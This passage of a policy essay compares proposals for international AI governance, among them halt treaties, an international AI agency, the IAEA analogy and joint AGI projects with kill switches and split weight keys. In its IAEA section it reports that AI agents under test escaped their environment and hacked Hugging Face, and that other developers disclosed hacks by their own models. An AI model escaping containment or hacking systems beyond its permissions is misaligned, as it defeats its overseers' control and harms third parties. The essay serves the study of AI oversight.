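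The arithmetic is persuasive for anyone who already wants a halt lasting decades, but it gives less assurance that the restrictions would stay narrow. Officials of the technical body could redefine restricted research, subject to the council's veto, and the drafters expect to add other approaches to AI if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence. Researchers could ask which research was restricted or request a change, but no independent body could overrule the answer. States would impose the penalties under national law, so researchers might be able to challenge them in countries with independent courts but would have little protection elsewhere.

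Scher and colleagues also discuss the fear that such a treaty would help authoritarian governments. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. If they are right, a halt would prevent the greater concentration of power. But their reply leaves open how the American and Chinese governments would use their new surveillance powers during the halt. They suggest narrow powers, multilateral controls and transparency as safeguards, yet none of the treaty's articles lets a citizen challenge an official who abuses these powers.

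The other treaties would intrude less at first. Miotti's would regulate developers and hardware, and the one proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would add identity checks on cloud computing customers. If training methods kept improving, though, both regimes would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers or leave increasingly capable models unregulated. A government that rejects limits on research as too intrusive may therefore have to choose later between more intrusive monitoring and a weaker treaty.

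### What governments have taken up

Governments have so far endorsed testing and reporting. On 9 November 2026 the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed the Paris Call for AI Security with executives of ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) cites a statement by the Canadian prime minister's office for these names. Two weeks later the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to the news agency dpa-AFX.

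ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the signatories promised. They will develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models, covering both misuse and loss of control, and publish the non-sensitive results in a shared repository. Developers promise to disclose known risks, give qualified independent evaluators access, and create ways to shut down their models. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders.

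These promises would give outsiders standards and information by which to judge developers, but no way to penalise them. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency's communiqué includes no timetable or sanctions. Macron has since argued that access to markets should depend on accepting the call's principles. That would give companies a commercial reason to sign, and to keep their promises if governments could later withdraw access.

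The Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety followed in Barbados on 23 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, closed it by calling on states to begin talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. Guterres wants states to develop it within a year, with "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*.

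The framework would not be a treaty. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, describes it in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* as a structure within which countries can build their own safety systems. Many would start with very little. High-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to figures from Gill in Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. The call is a political appeal by the hosts. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing, whose participation both the MIRI draft and the conditional treaty require.

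The reported commitments include no compute limit and no duty to pause training. They are closest to the preparations recommended by Scholefield and colleagues, who want incident reporting early because they expect evidence of actual harm to build support for a treaty. Scher and colleagues would also begin with transparency and confidence-building, then move to a halt in stages.

At Bridgetown, Mottley went further than either call. She said that an AI laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should buy a model only if it had a switch to cut the model off in an emergency. Developers would then have to answer directly to a country that has no leading laboratory and little say over the countries that do. None of the three drafts gives a small state either right.

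## How would an international AI agency work, and who would oversee it?

An international agency could employ inspectors and scientists who work for neither the US nor the Chinese government, and it could hear complaints from countries as small as Barbados. But the agency would itself hold power, so someone would need to be able to correct or dismiss its officials.

Llerena offers a detailed plan for an international AI agency, which he calls the Global Organization for High-Risk Artificial Intelligence. He compared eleven existing treaties and based the plan mainly on parts of the ones covering drugs and endangered species.

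### Llerena's organisation

National officials would do most of the daily work. Under CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, each member state has a Scientific Authority, which judges whether trade would harm a species, and a Management Authority, which issues permits. Llerena proposes that every state set up the same two authorities for AI. States would outlaw high-risk models by default, and the two authorities would run the licensing system for them. The Scientific Authority would estimate how likely a model was to cause harm and to meet global safety standards. The Management Authority would have to accept these findings on scientific matters, but it would decide whether to grant the licence and could add conditions.

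The split gives scientists some protection from a government that wants its own company to win, though it may not be much. In the United States, both CITES authorities are offices of the Department of the Interior, and a president could similarly put both AI authorities under one political appointee. Llerena notes that American developers might also challenge the licensing law in court as a restriction on free speech.

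An international secretariat would arrange meetings, write reports, carry out technical studies and keep the treaty text. It would also receive warnings about dangerous models and decide, with advice from a control board, who else should be told, which is more power than a conference office usually has. As a funding model, Llerena points to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which has a fund to support developing countries. A similar fund for AI could pay for scientific authorities in countries with few experts.

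The neutral experts would work in a separate World Artificial Intelligence Organization. Llerena models it on the World Health Organization, which judges how harmful a drug is before governments vote on restricting it. The AI body would assess what a model can do, and governments would have to accept its scientific findings. Given the size of the threat, Llerena wants the organization to be permanent, unlike the scientific advisers to the biodiversity convention, who meet only from time to time.

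An International High-Risk AI Control Board would press governments to comply, much as the International Narcotics Control Board does. The UN's Economic and Social Council elects the narcotics board's thirteen members for five years. If a country becomes a centre of illegal drug production, the narcotics board can consult its government, ask for remedies, offer help with a study and, if all this fails, alert the other parties and the public. The AI board would take similar steps if developers in a country were illegally training dangerous models. It would therefore rely on damage to reputation and couldn't force a powerful government to act.

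A Commission on High-Risk Artificial Intelligence, made up of states, would make decisions. It would sort models and chips into risk tiers, with stricter rules for higher tiers, and states could appeal to the Economic and Social Council. All parties to the treaty would also meet regularly to vote on amendments and review how well the treaty was working.

For example, a Canadian company might get a licence at home and release a model. Japanese scientists then find that the model can help someone design a virus, and Japan notifies the secretariat, which tells Canada, the company and anyone else who needs to know. The neutral experts assess the model, and the commission moves it to a higher tier. Canada must now apply the stricter rules or appeal. If it does neither, the control board presses Canada, at first privately, and another state can take Canada to the International Court of Justice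 or to arbitration. Some treaties allow arbitration only if both sides consent, so Llerena wants either side to be able to start a binding procedure alone. He also wants judges who understand the science.

He would also let states take some complaints to the UN Security Council, as the Biological Weapons Convention does, although the permanent members could again use their vetoes.

### Neutral experts and advocates

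Llerena separates the neutral experts from the control board to protect public trust in the experts. Officials whose job is to get dangerous models restricted have a reason to find models dangerous. If they also wrote the risk assessments, a government that disliked a result could dismiss it as campaigning. The narcotics board, however, does both kinds of work. It compiles drug statistics, which requires impartiality, and it presses governments to act.

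Llerena doesn't fully keep to his own rule. He has the neutral experts assess models but the control board assess chips, although a chip's capabilities are just as technical. The neutral experts may also raise the alarm about a model and then judge whether the alarm was justified. He doesn't specify who would choose these experts. As he points out, AI talent is concentrated in private companies, so an expert might have to assess the model of a former employer or of its main competitor.

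The organisation would still answer to states. The UN General Assembly elects the 54 states on the Economic and Social Council. If Llerena's bodies worked like the ones they are modelled on, the council would elect the commission and the control board, could remove board members under certain conditions, and could reverse the commission's decisions. Developers and citizens would have much less say. A company that thought the commission had misjudged its model would have to persuade a government to appeal. None of the nine components Llerena lists is an auditor or ombudsman for the organisation's own staff, so a company would have nowhere in the organisation to complain if an official leaked its secrets.

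### Auditing governments instead of laboratories

Ho and colleagues describe a looser body, an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set safety standards, help countries put them into practice and perhaps monitor compliance. In the mildest form of monitoring, governments report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, go further and check whether countries have adopted the right regulations. Such bodies sometimes also check whether officials enforce them. The most intrusive form would include inspections of large data centres. Ho and colleagues expect more intrusive monitoring to be harder to agree on.

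"International Institutions for Advanced AI" leaves open who would run the organisation. Its members might be governments alone or include other groups. It might monitor compliance independently or with industry associations, in which case companies would help judge their own compliance. Three of the paper's eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind and another at OpenAI, which is a reason to look closely at the role of industry. The paper also acknowledges that it is unclear which procedures would make the organisation both legitimate and effective.

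Robert Trager, one of the eleven, led a more specific proposal, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). It calls for an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or models, auditing whether each country had adopted the agreed rules and was enforcing them. Member states would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries chips. Aviation has a similar arrangement. Ho and colleagues mention that states close their airspace to flights from places that lack the aviation organisation's certification.

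| Design | What the agency does | What national regulators do | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llerena | Assesses models, sets risk tiers, presses states to comply | License training and release, keep records, penalise developers | Court or arbitration rulings, suspension of a state's rights, bad publicity |
| Ho and colleagues | Sets standards, helps countries adopt them, may monitor compliance | Make and enforce the rules for developers | Possibly import restrictions or loss of access to AI and computing power |
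| Trager and colleagues | Audits and certifies countries | Supervise developers | Restrictions on trade with uncertified countries |

Certifying countries has advantages for accountability. Companies would answer to regulators at home, where many of them can challenge unfair decisions in court. International auditors would not need to hold model weights, so they would have fewer secrets to leak and less power to abuse. Member states could supervise such a small agency fairly easily.

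The drawback is that the agency would see only the national regulator's work, not the laboratory's. If the regulator missed a dangerous training run, the auditors might not find out until long afterwards. In aviation, officials can learn from a crash and tighten the rules, but with AGI they might not get the chance. Trade restrictions would also deprive careful developers in badly governed countries of their foreign customers, while letting reckless developers in certified countries keep theirs.

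Large countries would face little risk of exclusion. Members would lose almost nothing by excluding a small state, but if they excluded the United States, they would lose many of the best models and probably their supply of advanced chips. They would therefore be tempted to certify the United States whatever the auditors found. If they did, the agency would hold small states to account but not the leading AI power.

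Trager's plan also covers only civilian AI. That makes it easier for governments to accept, but a defence ministry could build an AGI without being audited. Many national regulators couldn't oversee such a project either. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), exemptions for defence and national security recur in these countries' AI rules. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems sold exclusively for military use. Governments often don't publish any separate rules they have for defence, so outsiders can't tell whether such rules exist.

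### The comparison with nuclear inspection

The usual model for a stronger agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI and UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a similar agency for AI in 2023, as Afina and Lewis (2023) report in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has since cited the IAEA as an example too.

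Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, accepts that IAEA inspections give confidence that states are not diverting nuclear material, but argues that the nuclear model suits AGI badly. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* summarises his reasons: AI is intangible, private companies dominate the field, and nobody has established how AI could destroy the world. Afina and Lewis also think AI and nuclear technology are too different for the model to work.

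The most serious of these objections is that inspectors can't detect the copying of a model's weights by taking inventory, as they can detect missing plutonium. If a plant has declared 100 kilograms of plutonium and inspectors find 92, they know that eight are missing, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place.

Inspectors can count chips, much as they account for plutonium. Ho and colleagues regard inspections of large data centres as partly analogous to the IAEA's work. Llerena suggests that states report their advanced chips, chip factories and data centres, as well as the sites where they store or destroy chips. But a correct count shows only where the chips are, and chips in a declared data centre may be training a forbidden model. Llerena therefore draws on a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit to adapt chips so that impartial inspectors can find out what training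 the chips have done. This still wouldn't cover everything, because some drug-discovery models are dangerous without being large, and someone can fine-tune an existing model into a harmful one using far fewer chips.

Nuclear inspectors also have a clearer idea of what to look for than AI inspectors would. As Llerena describes it, a state uses its material either for peaceful purposes, such as energy, or to build a weapon. The division is not quite that clean, since the same enrichment plant can serve both purposes, but everyone agrees on what a bomb is. An AI developer may try to build a safe system and discover later that it is dangerous. A hospital and an army can also use the same model without changing it. While alignment remains unsolved, an inspector can't assume that a model is harmless just because all its users are peaceful.

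The IAEA, which states founded in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology, also polices that technology, and AI agencies might do better to avoid combining the two roles. Llerena notes that the aims of nuclear regulation can conflict. They were part of a bargain under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons accepted inspections in return for access to nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament by the nuclear powers. The treaty did not oblige the nuclear powers to accept inspections themselves. An AI agency could offer access to advanced models in return for inspections, but those models might be what the inspectors were trying to contain. If the agency's popularity depended on the models it supplied, its officials would also have a reason to play down the models' dangers. Ho and colleagues propose that a separate institution distribute AI, which would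 at least keep the inspectors out of that work.

Defenders of the comparison reply that regulators can learn from nuclear governance without copying it. An essay published by CIRSD, an international relations think tank, says American policy helped produce decades of widely effective nuclear governance and calls the parallels with AI "hopefully instructive". A commentary from RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, acknowledges that anyone can use AI tools while few people have access to nuclear technology. But it argues that a mature agency still offers lessons for AI, and that regulators who apply them well could avoid decades of back and forth.

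The defenders are right that some of Stewart's objections are not decisive. Private companies own many nuclear reactors, and inspectors still visit them. The claim that nobody knows how AI could cause a catastrophe has also weakened since 2023. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* adds that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed hacks by their own models during tests. These incidents don't show that AI could wipe out humanity, but they are evidence that developers can lose control of AI systems.

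AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes a different criticism, that the nuclear framework raises false expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. This is persuasive for a medical chatbot or a self-driving car, but less so for AGI. AGI can by definition do most intellectual work, so a medical or transport regulator would see only part of what it can do.

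The defenders still have no good answer to the problem of copying. An AI agency could inspect training while the most capable models need large data centres, but it couldn't account for leaked copies. The IAEA is probably a better precedent for how states can supervise an agency. Its Board of Governors, drawn from 35 states, appoints the director general with the approval of the General Conference, in which every member state has a seat. The board also approves each state's inspection agreement, and the conference elects board members. Llerena proposes this structure as an alternative to his UN commission. The director general would answer to a superior who could ask difficult questions, but developers and citizens would again have to go through their governments.

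### What governments have asked the UN to consider

On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a short joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission, included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The statement stayed open to others, and a day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed at the launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

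The signatories want companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when an AI system crosses a capability threshold.

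The statement's proposal could mean a powerful agency or a fairly weak one. To enable verification, the institution might send its own inspectors into data centres, or it might only lend equipment to national regulators. It would call states together after a model crossed a threshold, but the signatories don't propose giving those states the power to stop the developer. As Hindustan Times points out, the statement is not binding and doesn't set the thresholds. It also doesn't openly call for a slowdown. In *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), a columnist for The Tribune sees the IAEA as the underlying model, although the signatories never name it.

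They also leave open who would oversee the institution. They insist on human oversight of AI and independent evaluation of companies, but they don't propose any way to appoint the institution's head, audit its staff or hear complaints against it. A one-page appeal has little room for such detail. A body that only published standards and called meetings would need little supervision, but inspectors with access to laboratories would need far more. Governments would find it easier to agree on how to supervise inspectors before anyone held the posts.

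Guterres welcomed the call the same day. The next day, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre (2026) recounts in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. The United States and China instead set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The Tribune objects that the two countries have not agreed on what counts as an incident, and that the channel neither verifies anyone's behaviour nor includes other countries.

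Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, wants countries to act immediately under their own laws. He calls for licences before development and before release, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to AI that improves itself. Countries would also bar companies that failed basic safety requirements from their markets. This resembles Trager's trade restrictions, but it would penalise the company that broke the rules and not more careful companies in the same country. It would also need no new international body, so governments could act without waiting for the United States.

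### The UN's scientific panel

The UN already has a group of neutral experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025 to assess existing research and inform policy without prescribing it. The panel grew out of a report by Guterres's advisory body on AI, according to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026). At a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, the panel released a preliminary report with evidence of human rights violations, harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions.

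The panel's first brief on a single theme appeared on the day of the Finnish and Norwegian call. It covered AI safety and the risk of losing human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling" after the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier. The panel can therefore respond to events fairly quickly and give the same evidence to every government, including those with no AI experts of their own.

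But the panel can't license a model, inspect a data centre or order a company to stop. If it judged a model dangerous, no government would have to act on the finding, whereas Llerena's commission would have to accept the scientific findings of his neutral experts. The panel also depends on what others disclose. Guterres has encouraged AI companies and safety institutes to engage with it, but a company can presumably decline to share a bad test result.

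In 2023, Ho and colleagues foresaw further difficulties with a scientific commission of this kind. A recent assessment by the UN's climate panel had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 scientific papers, while research on the risks of advanced AI was sparse. With less established science to rely on, experts find it harder to resist governments that want a convenient answer. Government representatives work with scientists to approve the climate panel's key documents line by line, and any changes must be consistent with the underlying report. This makes it harder for governments to disown the result, but it also gives them influence over the wording. Ho and colleagues want a clear buffer between experts and politicians, much as Llerena wants one between experts and advocates.

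States could turn the panel into the scientific arm of a future agency. Its members would then need a legal right to examine unreleased models, since published research often appears too late to prevent a dangerous release. They would also learn secrets valuable to companies, armies and terrorists, so they would need far stricter rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality than experts who mostly review published work.

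## How would a joint international AGI project work, and who would control it?

If states built AGI in a joint project, the same organisation could both enforce the limits on AI and own the most dangerous technology those limits cover, so somebody would need the power to stop that organisation.

### The plans of 1946

American officials once planned something similar for nuclear weapons. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee on atomic energy under Dean Acheson. The committee relied on a board of consultants, which was led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, and included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Their work became the US State Department's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

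The consultants doubted that inspectors could police dangerous work if states kept doing it themselves. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, and control all mining of these materials, all production plants and all research on explosives. States would have kept other research and the safer kinds of power reactor, under licences and inspections. The authority's monopoly on mining would have made inspection easier, because any state that mined uranium for itself would have been breaking the rules, whatever its reason.

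*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* described in detail what the authority would do but left its form of organisation to later negotiations. President Truman's administration adopted the plan as official policy that year, according to Milestone Documents' *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented an amended version to the United Nations. He added penalties for violations and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto and wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, while the Americans would give them up only once the controls were working. The UN never put the plan into effect.

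### One laboratory for the world

The closest equivalent for AI is the consortium that Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Hausenloy et al. think that audits of finished models come too late, because a system's abilities may improve rapidly during training. They want constant oversight of training, with the means to abort it.

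The member states would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computation. The paper suggests 10^24 calculations, the level above which Miotti's treaty and the MIRI draft also ban training. Cloud computing companies would block larger runs, which they could do fairly easily because they already track the size of their customers' jobs. Members would check one another's enforcement and stop exporting AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, could continue as before.

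MAGIC's scientists would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, then the state of the art, and try to make them easier to understand and to confine. They would first aim to match existing capabilities with a system they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly make it more capable, and if they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence yet for safer designs. They also see a danger in the research itself. If the scientists found a way to get GPT-4's abilities out of a much smaller network and the method leaked, someone could apply it to the largest networks and get a far more capable system. The consortium would therefore vet its findings before sharing them, even with its own members.

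The laboratory would have no connection to the internet. Its staff would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives and face prison for revealing secrets. The paper cites the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that such secrecy can work. This is a poor example because Klaus Fuchs and other spies inside the project passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

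Any country could join and share the benefits, starting with scientific results such as new medical treatments. But far fewer might take part in the most advanced research, for security reasons. Most members would then be enforcing a ban on behalf of a laboratory whose work they could not see.

The paper names no governing body and sets no voting rules. It says more about recruiting scientists, whom the consortium would choose for their expertise after checking for security risks and conflicts of interest. It explicitly sets aside whether a moratorium is politically feasible and what laws would enforce it, beyond suggesting that the United States and a few other countries could start with bans at home. Leaving out the politics is reasonable in a short paper, but leaving out internal control is more damaging, because the whole case for safety depends on somebody deciding that a system is not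 proven safe and making the scientists stop.

### A consortium with shareholders

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) discusses control in much more detail. The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote it, also posted it on a forum as *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026). He expects this work in progress to be wrong in many details and includes a draft treaty so that others can find the mistakes.

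The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of chips. Taiwan would not be a founder despite its chip factories, because its absence might make China more willing to join later. Other governments and very large companies could buy in.

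| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half split equally and half by population | Unclear for countries that have not joined |
| Later buyers | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only |

Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Major decisions include choosing the company that builds the AGI, deciding what values to train into it, deploying it, releasing its weights and punishing violations.

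How far the two-thirds rule would restrain the United States depends on which shares officials count. If they count all equity, the United States would need another 14.7 points, nearly everything the other founders hold. If they count only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 67 points, or 78%, while the founders are the only investors, and could pass a major decision by itself. The other founders' main protection would be the rule that six of the nine must agree, which lets any four of them block a decision, but the draft treaty leaves this rule out.

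The list of major decisions does not include starting or stopping a training run, so the United States could apparently order a run to continue even if every other member wanted to halt it, unless the run broke the project's safety policy. Members would adopt that policy by a two-thirds vote.

### What the consortium would monopolise

Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty implements this by requiring them to get the project's approval for any training run above 10^27 calculations and to let overseers check that the model will not be able to automate much of AI research. This threshold is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's, so the cluster of 1,000 chips that reached MAGIC's limit in a month would need about 80 years to reach it. Companies could therefore keep training very capable models, and the project's monopoly would mainly cover systems that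 might build their own successors.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. It would eventually build superintelligence. Forethought accepts that this plan would bring AGI sooner, in return for a lead big enough to let the project slow down at the most dangerous moments.

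Half the project's computing power would be in the United States. To prevent the Americans from taking over once they had AGI, the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founding states, so that six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock them.

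A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version, suggests Shamir's secret sharing for this. The method relies on a fact about curves. Two points are enough to fix a straight line, while a single point leaves infinitely many lines possible. In the same way, six points fix a curve of the form

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵.

The project would let s be the key that decrypts the weights, choose the other five numbers at random and give each founder one point on the curve. Any six founders could combine their points and work out s. Five founders would learn nothing about it, because for every possible key there is a curve that passes through their five points. (Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes this exactly true.)

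The method protects weights in storage. To train or run the model, the founders must decrypt the weights so that chips in an American data centre can process them. An American government willing to seize the data centre could try to copy the weights at that point, so the kill switches would have to work before it succeeded. Forethought also doubts that the United States would accept the switches and offers a milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. The draft treaty includes neither version of the switches, nor the division of the weights.

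### Who gets the profits

Members would receive profits in proportion to their investment and could buy advanced chips. Countries that stayed out but kept to the training limit and did not attack members would get part of the 10% reserve. Kenya, for example, would get roughly 0.06% of the profits if every country qualified, although it has about 0.7% of the world's people. It could also buy access to some of the project's models, and members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all trade in AI.

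These payments are partly a matter of fairness, but they also give outsiders a reason not to steal the weights or start a race. Outsiders would still have little say, because the board of governors would represent only countries that had contributed more than 1% of the investment. Forethought acknowledges that the design under-represents most of humanity and defends it as possibly the best that the United States would accept.

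### The satellite precedent

The voting system comes from Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) tells its history. The United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries. In 1964, two years after Congress passed the necessary law, the United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other firms to build the satellites. The network reached every continent in 1969.

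The United States began with about 60% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5% from other members, so the United States needed some European support. If members had not agreed on a budget, contract or launch after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so Europe could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

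The allies accepted American control partly because the agreements were temporary. New ones took effect in 1973, capping the American vote at 40% and phasing out COMSAT as manager. Forethought's draft treaty also copies this temporary status, requiring members to negotiate permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

Intelsat shows that a dominant country will sometimes share control of a valuable technology and later give up more of it. But the Americans expected their lead in satellites to shrink anyway, so they were trading away influence they would probably have lost. AGI might instead increase the lead of whoever controls it. Forethought recognises that the United States would then be less willing to make the trade. By the time its allies sought better terms, they would have been without the leverage to insist on them for five years.

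The nuclear record is less encouraging. Bostrom (2025) recalls in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that Roosevelt promised Churchill full cooperation on atomic energy after the war. Once the bomb worked, Congress cut off Britain and Canada with the McMahon Act of 1946, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense. The kill switches are meant to prevent a repeat of this, so their absence from the treaty text is a serious weakness.

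The United States would share some control in return for money, researchers and a secure supply of chips from its partners. The partners could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines. Such threats seem far-fetched today, but Forethought argues that governments would behave very differently if they believed AGI was close and feared losing all influence. In the newsletter version, the author says he has become more hesitant about the idea, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

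### A network of laboratories

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Yoshua Bengio (2023) proposes a network of independent non-profit laboratories instead of a single one. They would be based in different democracies and funded mostly by governments. Their only mission would be to defend humanity against rogue AIs, meaning powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not a human intended those goals. Since defenders may need an AI at least as capable as the attacker's, the laboratories would have to do frontier research.

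The laboratories would share results with one another but keep them from the rest of the world. If one laboratory lost control of an AI, or one country became a dictatorship, the others would have systems of similar strength to oppose it. This arrangement would give less protection against a mistake they all make. Laboratories that build on one another's methods could all train systems with the same hidden flaw.

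An umbrella organisation would set safety standards, coordinate the laboratories and perhaps pool their computing power. Bengio would link it to a global body such as the United Nations so that rich countries did not hold all the power. He wants the laboratories to be independent of companies and governments, because companies would push for profit and governments for military or economic dominance. The network's rules would forbid using its AI for either kind of dominance.

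Independence also makes the laboratories harder to hold to account. Governments could refuse to renew a laboratory's funding, the fiscal mechanism in Grant and Keohane's list, but that takes years to work. If a director ignored an urgent warning, somebody would need the authority to overrule her at once. In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, Bengio calls for strong governance with an international and democratic mandate, but neither text settles who would appoint the directors or whether the umbrella organisation could close a laboratory.

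### A company that anyone can buy into

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks a new international organisation would take too long to set up, and that existing companies could develop AGI instead if more people owned them. In his Open Global Investment model, one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation and sell shares around the world. In the American version with a single company, foreign governments could also invest, perhaps up to 20% each. Bostrom describes the model as close to the status quo and does not claim to be highly convinced of it.

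He expects wide ownership to protect the project from seizure. A treaty gives America's partners little security, because Congress can override it with a later law. But the US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes, and foreign shareholders can sue in American courts. Rich and influential shareholders would also oppose a seizure. A rival state that owned shares might be less desperate to race.

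Bostrom argues that the model would be fairer than a project run by the American government alone. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. If they owned the whole project in equal shares, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for the world's shareholdings is 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal but still extremely unequal.

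The comparison works better for profits than for power. Bostrom's example has three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, and he suggests that founders and other key parties might receive the strongest class. If founders held 1% of the shares, all in the strongest class, and the public held the rest at one vote per share, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom says that the numbers are only illustrative and that voting rights should ideally be spread widely, but the model does not guarantee that they would be.

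Foreign governments could get more direct protection from cryptographic keys. Each participating country would regularly send a signed message to the American data centres, which would keep running only while a minimum number of messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to withhold theirs to stop the machines. This would prevent a single ally from using the threat of a shutdown to extract concessions. The protection would work only if the American government could not bypass the check, for instance by replacing the hardware that carried it out.

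### From a citizen to the off switch

Suppose that a training run looks dangerous, and that an American and a Kenyan both want it stopped.

| Design | Who could halt the run | The American's route | The Kenyan's route |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Not specified | Elects a government that belongs to the consortium; the rest is open | The same, if Kenya joins |
| Forethought | The American government, with its majority; founding states, if they get kill switches | Elects the president, whose representative can outvote the board | None, unless Kenya invests enough for a seat, and then it can be outvoted |
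| Bengio's network | The laboratory's director, perhaps the umbrella organisation | Elects a government that helps to fund the laboratories and agree their rules | Asks Kenya's government to raise it with a UN body |
| Open Global Investment, one American company | The company's managers, the American government, perhaps foreign states with keys | Elects the president and Congress, or votes as a shareholder | Votes as a shareholder, or asks Kenya's government to use a key if it has one |

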